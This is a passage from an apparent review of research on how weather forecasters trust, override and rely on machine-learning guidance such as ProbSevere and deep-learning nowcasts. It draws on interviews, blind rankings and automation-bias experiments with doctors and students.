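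The third forecaster's work on that storm shows how a careful person can still add error. Each time the forecaster raised the confidence curve, a new radar scan showed a weaker storm. By the time the lowered curve went out, the storm looked organised again. The forecaster issued ten versions before the first long-lived tornado. Eventually, the forecaster kept the curve between 40% and 60% because the surrounding air still favoured a tornado. This was probably a better forecast than one that followed every scan, which would have meant reacting to noise.

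Across both cases, the forecasters mentioned raw radar data 46 times and WoFS 22 times when explaining their decisions. They hardly mentioned ProbSevere's tornado probability, though one of them thought a value of 9% was enough for an advisory. The forecasters had more trouble judging how long tornadoes would last, so a machine's first guess might help most with duration. Gillespie and colleagues did not test such a guess, and we cannot tell from these cases whether forecasters would improve it.

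### Edits to forecasts for the coming days

Much better records exist for slower forecasts. At the Weather Prediction Center in Maryland, forecasters edit national forecasts of rain for the next three days and of temperature for three to seven days ahead. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) evaluates years of these edited forecasts. The forecasters have hours to consider a change and work with daily totals over wide areas, so the results apply only loosely to storm warnings.

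For forecasts of at least an inch of rain in the first day, the forecasters' critical success index was 20% to 40% better than those of two leading American models over two decades. From 2008 to 2012 it was also 5% to 15% better than that of the European model. Novak and colleagues also compared the forecasters with an automatic blend of several models, corrected for their usual biases, that was ready about an hour before the forecasters' own product. In 2012 the two had statistically similar scores for both one and three inches of rain. For maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead, a corrected version of the European ensemble was significantly better than the forecasters.

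The same human work can therefore look valuable or pointless depending on the machine forecast it is compared with. In an earlier study, *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts versus Model Output Statistics*, Baars, Mass and Albright note that averaging the statistical guidance from two or more models had done particularly well against people in forecasting contests. A study of overrides that uses weak guidance as a baseline will overstate the forecaster's contribution, and a forecaster who beats the 2015 version of ProbSevere may have nothing to add to a current model.

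Novak and colleagues also sorted forecasters' temperature changes to MOS, the statistical guidance, by size, which comes closer to measuring selective overriding. Small changes were frequent and reduced the error by about 5%. Changes of 8°F or more were rare, but they were usually in the right direction and reduced the error by around 15%. This is consistent with forecasters being able to tell when the guidance is badly wrong.

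Another possible explanation is that forecasters who moved the temperature by 10°F were switching from one model to another. The MOS forecasts came from an American model, and the forecasters could also see the European one, which was often better. Switching between models is a useful skill, but software can do it too, as the automatic blend showed.

Novak and colleagues found that the forecasters' advantage over the European model's rain forecasts nearly doubled in five years. Drawing on their own experience at the centre, they credited a policy of starting from the best available guidance and changing it only when confidence was high. This policy is close to what supporters of a machine default recommend, and it seems to have increased the forecasters' contribution. But the toughest comparisons covered only 2011 and 2012, long before machine-learning weather models became competitive.

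### A proper test on deep-learning nowcasts

None of these studies gave forecasters a deep-learning nowcast to change. Researchers who did so would have to save the nowcast exactly as the forecaster saw it, including the model version and every run in the ensemble. They would also need a machine-only set of warnings. A model such as StormScope predicts radar echoes, not warnings, so they would have to decide in advance on a rule for turning its output into warnings. Without that rule, the machine-only version would depend on the forecaster's choice of storms, as it did in 2017. They could set the rule to produce about as many warnings as the forecasters do, so that neither side gains by warning more often.

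Overrides would be harder to record than they were with PHI, because forecasters don't edit the frames of a predicted radar loop. A forecaster who doubts the loop just expects the storm to arrive later or stay weaker, which leaves no trace in the software. Researchers would therefore have to ask for a quick probability before the forecaster looks at the nowcast and another afterwards. The first probability would also show how well the forecaster does alone, and researchers could check whether a simple average of forecaster and machine is more accurate than either.

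An office would need to record the time, direction and size of each override, with a short reason. It might then learn that changes prompted by spotter reports usually help and that changes made because a number felt too high usually don't. It would also need to score the storms that forecasters left alone, because accepting a mistake does as much harm as making a bad correction. The Weather Prediction Center has already published part of this analysis for its temperature forecasts, in charts that show the improvement over MOS at "adjusted stations only".

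The researchers should verify the forecasts against rain gauges, damage surveys and storm reports, since later radar frames or model output would favour a model trained to predict them. They would need to measure false-alarm area and lead time as well as hits, and to state beforehand how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. One suitable measure is relative economic value, which takes the user's costs into account; *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) lists it among the measures already used for thunderstorm forecasts.

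The test would also have to be much bigger than any so far, and include marginal storms and quiet days. If forecasters' overrides are right 60% of the time, researchers would need about 200 independent overrides to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from coin-tossing. If forecasters override the machine on one storm in ten, that means about 2,000 storms, compared with 186 in Harrison's 2017 cases. The number would be higher in practice because storms on the same day tend to share the same errors.

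## What makes forecasters trust or dismiss learned guidance

Nobody has run such a test yet. Most of the evidence on how forecasters regard machine-learning guidance comes from interviews, surveys and rankings, which record what forecasters think of a tool, not how they use it during a storm. These opinions can't show whether overrides help, but they can suggest why a forecaster likes one tool and ignores another.

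*An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* (Harrison, McGovern and colleagues, 2025) surveyed forecasters and researchers at the Hazardous Weather Testbed's 2021 Spring Forecasting Experiment and found that they judged machine-learning products much as they judged conventional ones. Researchers have often remarked, mostly from anecdote, that forecasters seem slow to adopt machine learning, and a common explanation is that nobody can follow how the models reach their answers. The survey is evidence against that explanation, but it isn't decisive, because people who attend a testbed have come to try new products.

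The survey found that operational forecasters, other researchers and academics differed notably over what makes a new product succeed in operations. A developer's own sense of what matters is therefore a poor substitute for asking forecasters.

### Sixteen forecasters and six cards

For *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024), Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters, each from a different local office. The interviews took place online between October 2021 and May 2022 and lasted about an hour and a half each. The forecasters had worked for the service for between one and 29 years.

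Each forecaster reviewed one of two unfamiliar experimental products. Nine reviewed a convolutional neural network, a type of model designed for images, which gave the probability that a storm would be a supercell, part of a squall line or disorganised. The other seven reviewed a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, to give the probability of hail at least an inch across. Both products forecast up to 36 hours ahead, so they are better suited to planning for a day of storms than to deciding whether to issue a warning.

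The forecasters thought aloud throughout. They read an introductory slide and rated the product's trustworthiness from 0 ("can't be trusted at all") to 10 ("completely trustworthy"). Then they opened six virtual cards, each describing one feature of the product, and placed each under "Decrease", "No impact" or "Increase". At the end they rated the product again.

Four of the cards covered the same topics for both products. The others were specific to one product and included a comparison of the hail model with forecasts from the Storm Prediction Center, the national centre for severe-weather outlooks.

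| Card | Forecasters shown it | Raised trustworthiness | No impact | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (past performance) | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Technique | 16 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training | 16 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Developers | 16 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive display (storm type) | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Use with a second physical model (storm type) | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Input variables (hail) | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
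| Comparison with the Storm Prediction Center (hail) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The published counts for the training card add up to only 14.

The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8. Three of the seven forecasters who saw the hail product declined to give one because they felt they knew too little about it. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher. Cains and colleagues found no link between the ratings and years of experience.

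Verification is at the top of the table, but the table doesn't show whether forecasters' trust depends on a product's quality. Only three of the 94 recorded placements went under "Decrease", so almost anything the forecasters learned about a product made them trust it more. Most of what they learned was also favorable. Some were impressed by the storm-type network's scores, and the hail model's scores were comparable to those of the Storm Prediction Center. Some forecasters may also have been polite, because members of the wider research team had developed both products, although those developers took no part in the interviews. To find out whether trust depends on quality, researchers would have to give some forecasters a card with good scores and others a card with poor ones.

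The forecasters' reasons are more informative than the counts, partly because the same fact could raise one person's trust and lower another's. The developers had trained the storm-type network on the output of one physical model and then applied it to another. Two forecasters trusted the network less for that reason, while four trusted it more, some because they knew the second model well and could see that the predicted storms made sense. Human experts had also labelled the storm images used in training. One forecaster thought this made the network more trustworthy, provided the experts knew what they were doing, while another pointed out that experts disagree about how to classify storms.

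Even verification did not persuade every forecaster. Two placed the verification card under "No impact" because it gave too little information to interpret the statistics. Another correctly understood that the hail model did well on low-probability events, but doubted their own reading because this was so unlike the guidance they were used to.

### Checking the output against a picture of the storm

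Before opening any of the cards, forecasters compared the sample output with their own conceptual model of how such storms develop. Those who gave high first ratings tended to say the two matched. One gave the storm-type product "a solid 8" for this reason, but added that a mismatch would not have proved the product wrong.

A forecaster who follows guidance only when it matches their own expectation will always make the decision they would have made without it. The guidance can only make them more confident. Suppose a forecaster expects a line of storms to stay harmless, and a nowcast shows one cell strengthening sharply within 40 minutes. If the forecaster dismisses the nowcast because storms in that sort of air rarely strengthen, they lose its benefit just when it offers information they didn't already have.

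The check is still useful for catching nonsense, and a mismatch can prompt a closer look. One interviewee noticed a high supercell probability behind the leading line of storms, where they would not expect a supercell. They wanted to see which inputs had produced it, such as the rotation in the physical model's updrafts. This is probably the best response to a surprising forecast, but it takes time. A network that predicts radar images directly may also offer no such inputs to inspect, so developers are working on tools to explain its forecasts. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* that explanations increased users' trust, though this is an improvement only if the forecasts were reliable.

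Cains and colleagues suggest studying what forecasters do when an explanation of how the model works contradicts their physical understanding. Their own interviews can't show this, because the output looked reasonable to most participants.

### Trust through repeated use

Forecasters wanted to try the product themselves, and almost nothing on the cards could replace that. One said a paper might show that a model worked well where the study was done, but they would not necessarily believe it until they had tried it a few times themselves. Another said using a tool once or twice was not enough. Even a forecaster who gave the hail product a final rating of about 8 wanted personal experience with it before trusting it further.

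According to Cains and colleagues, forecasters decide gradually whether to trust guidance, in three overlapping phases. They get a quick introduction to it, then study it away from the forecast desk, and finally watch how it performs in real weather. Over the years they build what one interviewee called a "catalog or library" of which models do well in which situations.

The forecasters interviewed disagreed about how much they needed to know about how a model works. One said that if a model performed well they would "latch on to it right away" without knowing what was in it. Another distrusted any black box they had not both understood and seen in action, but said the details mattered less once they trusted a model. Several wanted technical material in training before the storm season, not during a severe event. On the whole, the interviews fit the survey result. Opacity bothers some forecasters,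 but seeing a model perform well over time can make up for much of it.

Personal experience is a weak test, though, because it usually covers few cases. If many forecasters each tried, on five storms, a hypothetical tool that is right 80% of the time, about 26% of them would see it fail at least twice. If they tried one that is right only half the time, about 19% would see it get at least four of the five right. Some forecasters would therefore reject the better tool, and others would adopt the worse one, based on what they had seen themselves. The experiments on algorithm aversion suggest that rejecting the better tool is the more likely mistake, although their participants were amateurs.

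A national verification study covers far more storms than one forecaster's experience. But forecasters can fairly object to relying on it alone, because a model that does well across the country may do badly in the mountains or with the shallow storms of one coast. Pooling the experience of many forecasters avoids some of the problems with both sources. At Germany's weather service, forecasters have been comparing a new global machine-learning model with other models in their daily work since September 2025, according to *AICON* (2026). That model is not a nowcast, but a service could test one the same way.

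Nowcasts might be easier to learn from than the products discussed in the interviews. A forecaster can check a prediction for the next half hour almost at once, and could do so dozens of times in a wet week. They would quickly learn how the nowcast handles ordinary showers, but little about how it handles tornadoes, because many forecasters see too few of them. They might then trust the nowcast in violent storms because it did well on ordinary showers, despite having hardly tested it there.

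### Why forecasters ignore tools they have nothing against

A forecaster may believe a tool is good and still never open it. Several interviewees said they had far more information than they could look at, especially during major events. One explained that forecasters have standby products they know well and must "pick and choose" among the new ones. Some offices check after an event whether a new tool would have helped, but only if they have time.

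Forecasters wanted to know what a product would add to their existing guidance. Those who saw the storm-type product welcomed it immediately because storm type is hard to predict and they had no similar guidance. They did not welcome the hail product in the same way. Its developers had designed it to resemble an existing Storm Prediction Center product, and forecasters noticed the similarity. Both products used machine learning, so trust in the technique had little to do with the difference.

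Warning forecasters already watch a radar loop and can project existing storms forward in a straight line by eye, so a learned nowcast that mostly does the same adds little. It is more useful to them when it shows new storms forming or existing ones growing. StormScope's advantage over the physical model on newly intense storms might therefore give forecasters a reason to consult it.

### Does calling it AI make a difference?

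In interviews, Cains and colleagues described the product to some forecasters as AI or machine learning and to others as "new guidance". They found no meaningful difference in how the two groups assessed it.

The small sample weakens this result. Six forecasters had the unlabelled version and ten had the labelled one. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of about two points, the true gap would have to be roughly three points for a comparison this small to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so a modest prejudice could easily go unnoticed. The unlabelled version also still named the technique, a convolutional neural network, and the term made two forecasters think of AI.

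Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*, asked about the label directly. Their 29 interviewees included the same 16 forecasters, so the two papers are not independent. The researchers interviewed the other 13 about a coastal fog product between December 2022 and July 2023. With twelve of the 29, the interviewers waited until the end to say that the product used machine learning, though several forecasters had already worked it out. None of the twelve said that this made them think less of the product. Several did not care how developers had built a tool so long as it performed well. Others became more interested, and one admitted to associating machine learning with "newer, better, shinier" science, but suspected that this was not the right way to think about it.

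Nearly all the forecasters who had a preference chose the term "machine learning" over "artificial intelligence", and only one of the 29 preferred the latter. "Artificial intelligence" reminded some of them of films in which robots take over. One sceptic came to think better of machine learning in general because the fog product turned out to resemble guidance they already used. Offices may win over doubtful staff more easily by showing them the product before telling them it uses machine learning.

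### Openness, caveats and the fear of replacement

None of the 29 forecasters opposed the use of machine learning in forecasting. Wirz and colleagues classed them as highly supportive, generally open, or open with reservations. They cautioned that this may understate opposition, because forecasters may not have wanted to sound hostile in front of researchers who work on AI, and those who dislike new guidance may have declined to take part.

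Many forecasters mentioned a fear of being replaced. Some felt it themselves, including one who expected AI to take over much of their job, while others had only heard it from colleagues. They generally said their commitment to protecting the public came first, and several expected to spend more time explaining forecasts to emergency managers and less time studying models. It is hard to judge how far to trust these statements, because a forecaster who ignored a good tool to protect their job would be unlikely to say so in a recorded interview and might not recognise the motive.

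The forecasters also worried about relying on the models too much. Some doubted that a model could catch extreme events when its training data contained few examples. A forecaster who had used machine learning in their master's research gave the most detailed warning: "It's really easy for those tools to become trusted", and then for people to use them in situations unlike the training data. For extremes, this forecaster would trust a physical model over a learned one. Yet they also said that learning how the fog product worked made them like it better, if anything, because it weighted its inputs more sensibly than the existing guidance. A forecaster's general attitude to machine learning may therefore be a poor predictor of how they will treat a particular tool.

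Other forecasters trusted the technology for mistaken reasons. Several believed that machine-learning models keep learning from their errors as they run, but developers usually train a model once and retrain it only occasionally. A forecaster who doesn't know this might assume that ProbSevere had learned from the shallow storm it underrated last week and trust its low probability for the next one, when the unchanged model would make the same error. Another interviewee praised AI for being free of human bias, although the storm-type network had learned from labels that people assigned by hand. Correcting these beliefs might lower some forecasters' trust, which would be an improvement.

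Opinions seemed to change during the study. The earlier interviewees were mostly hopeful about what machine learning might do one day. The later ones had more experience with it, named specific models such as GraphCast, and attached more conditions to their support. The number who were highly supportive stayed about the same. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds of interviews, which may have influenced what people thought of when they heard "AI".

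But the two rounds of interviews also differed in subject and participants. The first covered severe storms and included seven forecasters from the Weather Service's Central Region and none from its Western or Alaska regions. The second covered coastal fog and included six forecasters from the Western and Alaska regions and none from the Central Region. The extra caveats may reflect the passage of time, the subject or the people interviewed. The interviews also ended in July 2023, two years before the machine-learning version of ProbSevere became operational, so they are a poor guide to what forecasters think of current nowcasts.

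### Blind rankings of nowcasts

Two large studies asked forecasters to judge actual deep-learning nowcasts, not descriptions of them. In the first, Ravuri and colleagues recruited 56 Met Office forecasters whose work includes interpreting guidance and issuing warnings. Each forecaster ranked three nowcasts for 20 rain events, half medium and half heavy. One nowcast came from the new generative model, one from PySTEPS, which extrapolates the motion of the rain, and one from a neural network that tends to blur the rain. The researchers hid the methods' names, shuffled the order of the nowcasts, and showed maps for 30, 60 and 90 minutes ahead beside radar images of the observed rain.

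Forecasters ranked the generative nowcast first in 88% of the medium-rain judgements and 89% of the heavy-rain ones. Ten of them explained their choices in interviews. They found the blurred nowcast "too bland" and unrealistic, although it covered roughly the right area. They thought PySTEPS made the rain too intense and put it in the wrong places. The forecasters preferred the generative model for its detail and how well it captured the size and strength of storms. When they ranked another nowcast first, it was often because heavy rain had faded from the generative nowcast by 90 minutes or because the model had predicted isolated showers poorly.

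These preferences reflect qualities that the usual scores don't measure. In one case over eastern Scotland, the generative model and the blurrier networks had similar critical success indexes, yet 93% of the forecasters ranked the generative model first. Developers who improve only that score could produce a nowcast that forecasters would dismiss at a glance.

But the forecasters saw only one run from the generative model, not its full ensemble. Ravuri and colleagues found that the ensemble's runs differed too little compared with those of PySTEPS. Nobody could have noticed this from one run, so a forecaster might correctly judge the maps to be the best of the three and still be wrong to trust the ensemble's probabilities. All the events also came from days that the Met Office's Chief Forecaster had picked for their heavy rain, so we can learn little from the rankings about how forecasters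 would react to a nowcast that kept predicting downpours on quiet days.

In the second study, Chen and colleagues had 160 Chinese meteorologists rank the team's own model, Nowcast3D, against three others, again with the names hidden. Each meteorologist judged 23 cases. In 13 cases they could see what the radar later showed, and they ranked Nowcast3D first 57% of the time, compared with 27% for its closest rival. In the other ten they saw only the earlier radar images and the competing forecasts, as a forecaster on duty would, and they ranked Nowcast3D first 51% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random among four models.

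Ranking nowcasts without seeing the outcome is much closer to the forecaster's real problem. The two sets contained different storms, so their percentages are not directly comparable, and the small drop does not show that forecasters can recognise a good nowcast almost as well in advance as in hindsight. Forecasters may also have chosen the most realistic-looking forecast in both sets, and a realistic forecast can put the storm in the wrong place. A better design would use the same storms in both sets, with half the meteorologists seeing the outcome and half not. Researchers could then count how often the nowcast that looked best beforehand turned out to be best, and repeat the count for the storms in which every model failed.

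### From a preference to a warning

Neither ranking study shows what forecasters do with a nowcast during a live warning. Participants had to rank one nowcast first even if all were poor, whereas a forecaster on shift can ignore them all and go back to the velocity data. Participants compared the nowcasts only with one another, not with their own analysis. They didn't have to decide whether to warn, and they faced no consequences for being wrong. Similarly, forecasters' high ratings of StormScope in the 2026 testbed don't show whether the forecast changed anyone's decision.

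The interviews have the same limitation. Cains and colleagues found no obvious conflict between what forecasters said they wanted in an earlier survey and how they reacted to the cards, but forecasters answered both the survey and the interview questions in calm conditions. The researchers note the gap between intentions and behaviour, and recommend studying forecasters in training sessions and real operations.

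The 36-hour range of their products widens that gap. A forecaster planning for tomorrow afternoon has time to compare several models, wait for the next run and ask a colleague. At the warning desk, a nowcast may be out of date before the forecaster can check whether it makes sense. The interviewees, by contrast, spent most of a roughly 90-minute interview on a single product.

Where researchers have recorded forecasters' behaviour, it has sometimes changed for reasons that no one could have predicted from trust ratings. In the PHI trials, forecasters became much more willing to start from ProbSevere's probability between 2016 and 2017, probably because of the new trend curve. If asked how far they trusted ProbSevere, they might have given much the same answer in both years.

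## Is there automation bias at the warning desk?

No published experiment appears to measure automation bias in warning forecasters. The PHI trials came close, since the software logged when forecasters kept a first guess, but not what they would have decided without seeing it. The case for concern therefore rests on experiments with other people, mostly doctors. Wrong advice swayed most of them in some experiments and few in others, and the differences between experiments give some idea of when forecasters would be at risk.

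### How to measure it

To test for automation bias, researchers need to know what the forecaster would have done without the guidance. They could replay a past event, pause at a storm and ask the forecaster to record whether to warn. They would then show the guidance, ask the forecaster to decide again and compare the two decisions. They would already know from what the storm did next whether the guidance was right.

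*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance on AI, and 20 of them used some version of this procedure. The informative cases are those where the advice differs from the person's first decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four possible outcomes: someone who was wrong can switch to the correct advice or stay wrong, and someone who was right can keep their decision or switch to the wrong advice.

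Suppose two forecasters judge the same 100 storms, and the guidance is right on 80 of them. Before seeing the guidance, each forecaster is right on 75. Each disagrees with the guidance on 35 storms, of which the guidance is right on 20 and the forecaster on 15.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct guidance | 16 | 8 |
| Stayed with a wrong first decision | 4 | 12 |
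| Stayed with a correct first decision | 12 | 4 |
| Switched to wrong guidance | 3 | 11 |
| Final decisions that match the guidance | 84 | 84 |
| Final decisions that are correct | 88 | 72 |

Forecaster A followed correct guidance in 16 of 20 cases (80%) and resisted wrong guidance in 12 of 15 (80%). Forecaster B followed correct guidance 40% of the time and resisted wrong guidance 27% of the time, and would have done better without the guidance.

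Overall agreement with the guidance doesn't show any of this, because both forecasters end up agreeing with it on 84 storms. They had agreed with it from the start on 65 of those. On the other 19 they switched to it, which corrected some mistakes and introduced others. The switching rate, another common measure for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives a formula, doesn't distinguish the forecasters either, because both switched in 19 of 35 disagreements.

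Rarely resisting wrong guidance can be sensible. A forecaster who always followed the guidance would resist none of its errors but would still be right about 80 storms, which is better than 75. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore compares people with the best result they could get by combining their own predictions with the AI's. To show bias, researchers would have to show that the forecaster had evidence against the guidance and neglected it.

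In the example, the forecaster and the guidance both got five storms wrong from the start. According to Raees and Papangelis, an older scoring method counts such cases as over-reliance, while the method used here leaves them out because the advice didn't change the forecaster's judgement. Neither method is quite right for warnings. A forecaster might see little in a shallow storm, notice that ProbSevere also rates it low, and never return to it. Without that reassurance, they might have opened the velocity data on the next scan. Researchers would need a second group of forecasters, working the same storms without guidance, to detect this kind of omission. That group would also show how often forecasters change their minds simply because new radar data has arrived.

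Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer may itself reduce automation bias. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, lay people judged whether defendants were guilty with help from a supposed AI system, and its wrong answers misled them more when they saw those answers before making their own judgement. Forecasters using ProbSevere usually have its contours on the screen from the start. An experiment that made them decide first could therefore make them look less biased than they are at work.

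### Students deciding whether to close a school

The closest experiment on weather is Short's (2026) master's thesis at Colorado State University, *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*. Psychology students decided whether a school should close because of snow, under a rule to close for six inches or more. Each student saw 20 snowfall forecasts from fictitious weather services and, after each decision, learned how much snow fell. For some students the forecasts pointed to the right decision 70% of the time, and for others 90%. Half the forecasts came with raw data, shown as icons for temperature, humidity and pressure and a map of the storm.

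Short ran the experiment twice, with 208 students and then with 163, and changed only the raw data. In the first run, the data always matched the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong, as if the weather had turned out differently. In the second, the data matched the snow that actually fell, as if the service had miscalculated, so a student who could read the icons perfectly would have caught every error.

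Students agreed with the 90% services about 90% of the time and with the 70% services nearly as often, about 85% of the time in the first experiment and 82% in the second. Short regards this as too much dependence, on the principle that people should depend on a forecast in proportion to its reliability. That principle is doubtful, because someone who can't tell which forecasts are wrong should follow all of them and be right 70% of the time. If they followed a random 70% of the forecasts and did the opposite on the rest, they would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

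The version with the miscalculating service is a fairer test of automation bias, because the evidence against a wrong forecast was on the screen. Students went against the forecast more often when they had the raw data, mainly with the 70% service. But their decisions were no more accurate, so they were not picking out the wrong forecasts. Several said the icons confused them, so some may have failed to understand the contrary evidence rather than neglected it. In the first experiment, where the raw data could not expose an error, showing the data made decisions worse.

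About four in five students nonetheless preferred the forecasts with raw data, and more than half wrongly thought those forecasts were more accurate. When the data could reveal errors, students reported more trust in the forecasts shown with data but followed them less. A researcher who had only the trust ratings would have concluded that students followed them more.

The thesis also contains evidence of under-reliance. With the 90% services, students in both experiments were right significantly less than 90% of the time, so they would have done better by following every forecast. They remembered the services as wrong 16% to 18% of the time, but the true figure was 10%. They were also warier of forecasts close to six inches, where a small error would change the decision. That was reasonable, since every consequential error in the experiment was near six inches.

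None of this gives the two rates from the worked example. The students saw the forecast before they made any decisions, so nobody can tell which decisions it changed. They also had one simple task and no storm to watch. Most research on the subject has a similar weakness, and in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice, and doctors who don't

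The most alarming figures come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly. These percentages compare different mammograms, so they don't show how many correct judgements the suggestions overturned, but a gap that large is hard to explain unless wrong suggestions swayed the readers.

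Experience gave more complete protection in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers judged the same scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% without AI to 23% with it. Among very experienced readers it stayed at 63%, but that group was only a handful of people.

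*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) came nearest to the ideal procedure. It asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with a real AI model's predictions on screen. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test.

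In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted judgements, or about 7%, a pathologist changed a right answer to a wrong one when the AI's prediction was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues report this as the rate of automation bias and note that earlier medical studies found 6% to 11%. But the 560 include all the cases where the AI was right and all those where the pathologist was wrong to begin with. Forecaster B in the worked example switched to wrong guidance on 11 of 100 storms, but could have done so on only 15. The pathologists' rate must also be higher than 7% when measured only on cases where they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Some of the 38 changes may have nothing to do with the AI, because people who estimate the same image twice sometimes give different answers, and no group repeated the task without AI.

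In another 29 judgements, the AI was right and the expert switched from a wrong answer to a right one. Following the AI therefore did slightly more harm than good to the experts' judgements of which side of 25% an image fell. Yet their estimates became more accurate on average, with the typical error falling from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. Average error alone would have made the AI look clearly successful.

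Intensive-care doctors resisted bad advice much better. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 38 doctors in a simulated ward chose drug doses for patients with sepsis before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations and made a third of them unsafe. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, and 29% of the safe ones. They were under no time pressure, and the unsafe doses were extreme. Errors in a nowcast are rarely that obvious, since a storm displaced by 15 kilometres looks as plausible as one in the right place.

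Even these doctors may have been influenced by the advice they rejected. Festor and colleagues also calculated how far each doctor's dose moved toward the recommended one, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations. A forecaster could likewise reject a nowcast's 80% probability as absurd but still raise their own estimate from 20% to 40%.

Advice that is sometimes wrong can still help on balance. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that people reading X-rays were 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would raise overall accuracy if it was right more than about a quarter of the time. But an overall gain can hide a loss on serious cases. The students in the study improved by 4.4 points overall but got 3.4 points worse on images that showed disease.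 At a warning desk, the equivalent would be better decisions about harmless storms but more missed tornadoes.

### Time pressure, workload and tools that are usually right

Warning forecasters are short of time, but the evidence is unclear on whether this makes them rely more on a machine. Rosbach and colleagues gave the pathologists ten seconds for half of the images. The pathologists switched to a wrong answer 19 times with the time limit and 19 times without it. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its number), their average reliance rose only from 0.48 to 0.54. The wrong answers were further from the truth under the time limit, but with 19 cases in each condition that could easily be chance. Other experiments have found that people rely on automation less when time is short. A countdown also poorly imitates the pressure of a warning shift, which comes from having several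 storms to deal with.

Multitasking is probably the more serious risk. According to Rosbach and colleagues, most research links automation bias to multitasking, although it also occurs when people have a single task. They draw on a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which describes people trusting the machine instead of actively searching for information. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* cites work by Manzey and others in which automation reduced how often people cross-checked its output. A forecaster with one storm has little reason to skip the velocity data, but a forecaster with eight has to skip something, and a low ProbSevere value is a reason to skip a particular storm. Short cites a finding that trust predicts dependence less well when workload is high, so even a forecaster who thinks poorly of the tool might skip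 a storm because of its low value.

The effort of correcting a suggestion matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct the wrong ones when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A busy forecaster in the PHI trials might have let a poor outline stand to avoid moving their own by hand. In the log this would look like misplaced trust, but easier editing tools would fix it.

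The forecaster's tools are also usually right, at least about ordinary storms, so the tools' errors are hard to study. If guidance were wrong about five storms in 100, and a forecaster working alone would have judged three of those five correctly, researchers would get three chances per 100 storms to see whether the guidance misled the forecaster. Experimenters get round this by making errors common, as with the 12 wrong suggestions in 40 mammograms. But people who see that many errors have good reason to become suspicious, so such experiments could understate how readily forecasters would follow a tool that rarely fails.

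Adding a second forecaster to the desk may not reduce automation bias. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites a flight-simulator experiment in which crews were as prone to it as people working alone. Another simulator study found less of it when people were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Forecasters are responsible for their warnings, but the lopsided criticism of overrides that Snellman described could make them more likely to follow the machine.

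Labelling a nowcast as AI-generated may also affect whether forecasters correct its errors. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI system had given it. The label made no difference to forecasters in the interviews, but those interviews did not give them an error to correct.

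### What forecasters have that doctors in an experiment lack

A forecaster who follows a wrong nowcast gets a new radar scan within minutes and can reconsider, whereas the radiologists and pathologists had a single fixed image. Forecasters should therefore be able to correct many errors of commission sooner. If they issue a warning because the guidance jumps to 80%, and the next two scans show the storm weakening, they can cancel it, although people will already have taken shelter. New scans help much less with errors of omission, because someone has to be examining the storm to notice the change.

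Feedback also comes sooner than in much of medicine, so in principle forecasters could learn which kinds of storm a tool gets wrong. But in the snowfall experiments, students learned how accurate each forecast had been immediately after every decision and still overestimated how often the reliable services failed, and forecasters get patchier feedback than those students did.

Forecasters' best protection is probably the habit of comparing sources. People who work mostly from raw radar data, as the tornado forecasters in the 2017 PHI cases did, are unlikely to follow a tool blindly, at least when they are watching a dangerous storm and researchers are listening. But people who have other sources may not use them to investigate a suspicious recommendation. The half of the intensive-care doctors who wore working eye-trackers looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they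 did not look back any more often at the patient's chart or monitor, where they might have found out what was wrong. They had already examined the patient, so this may have been a sensible use of their time. A forecaster has more reason to look again if the storm has changed since the last scan.

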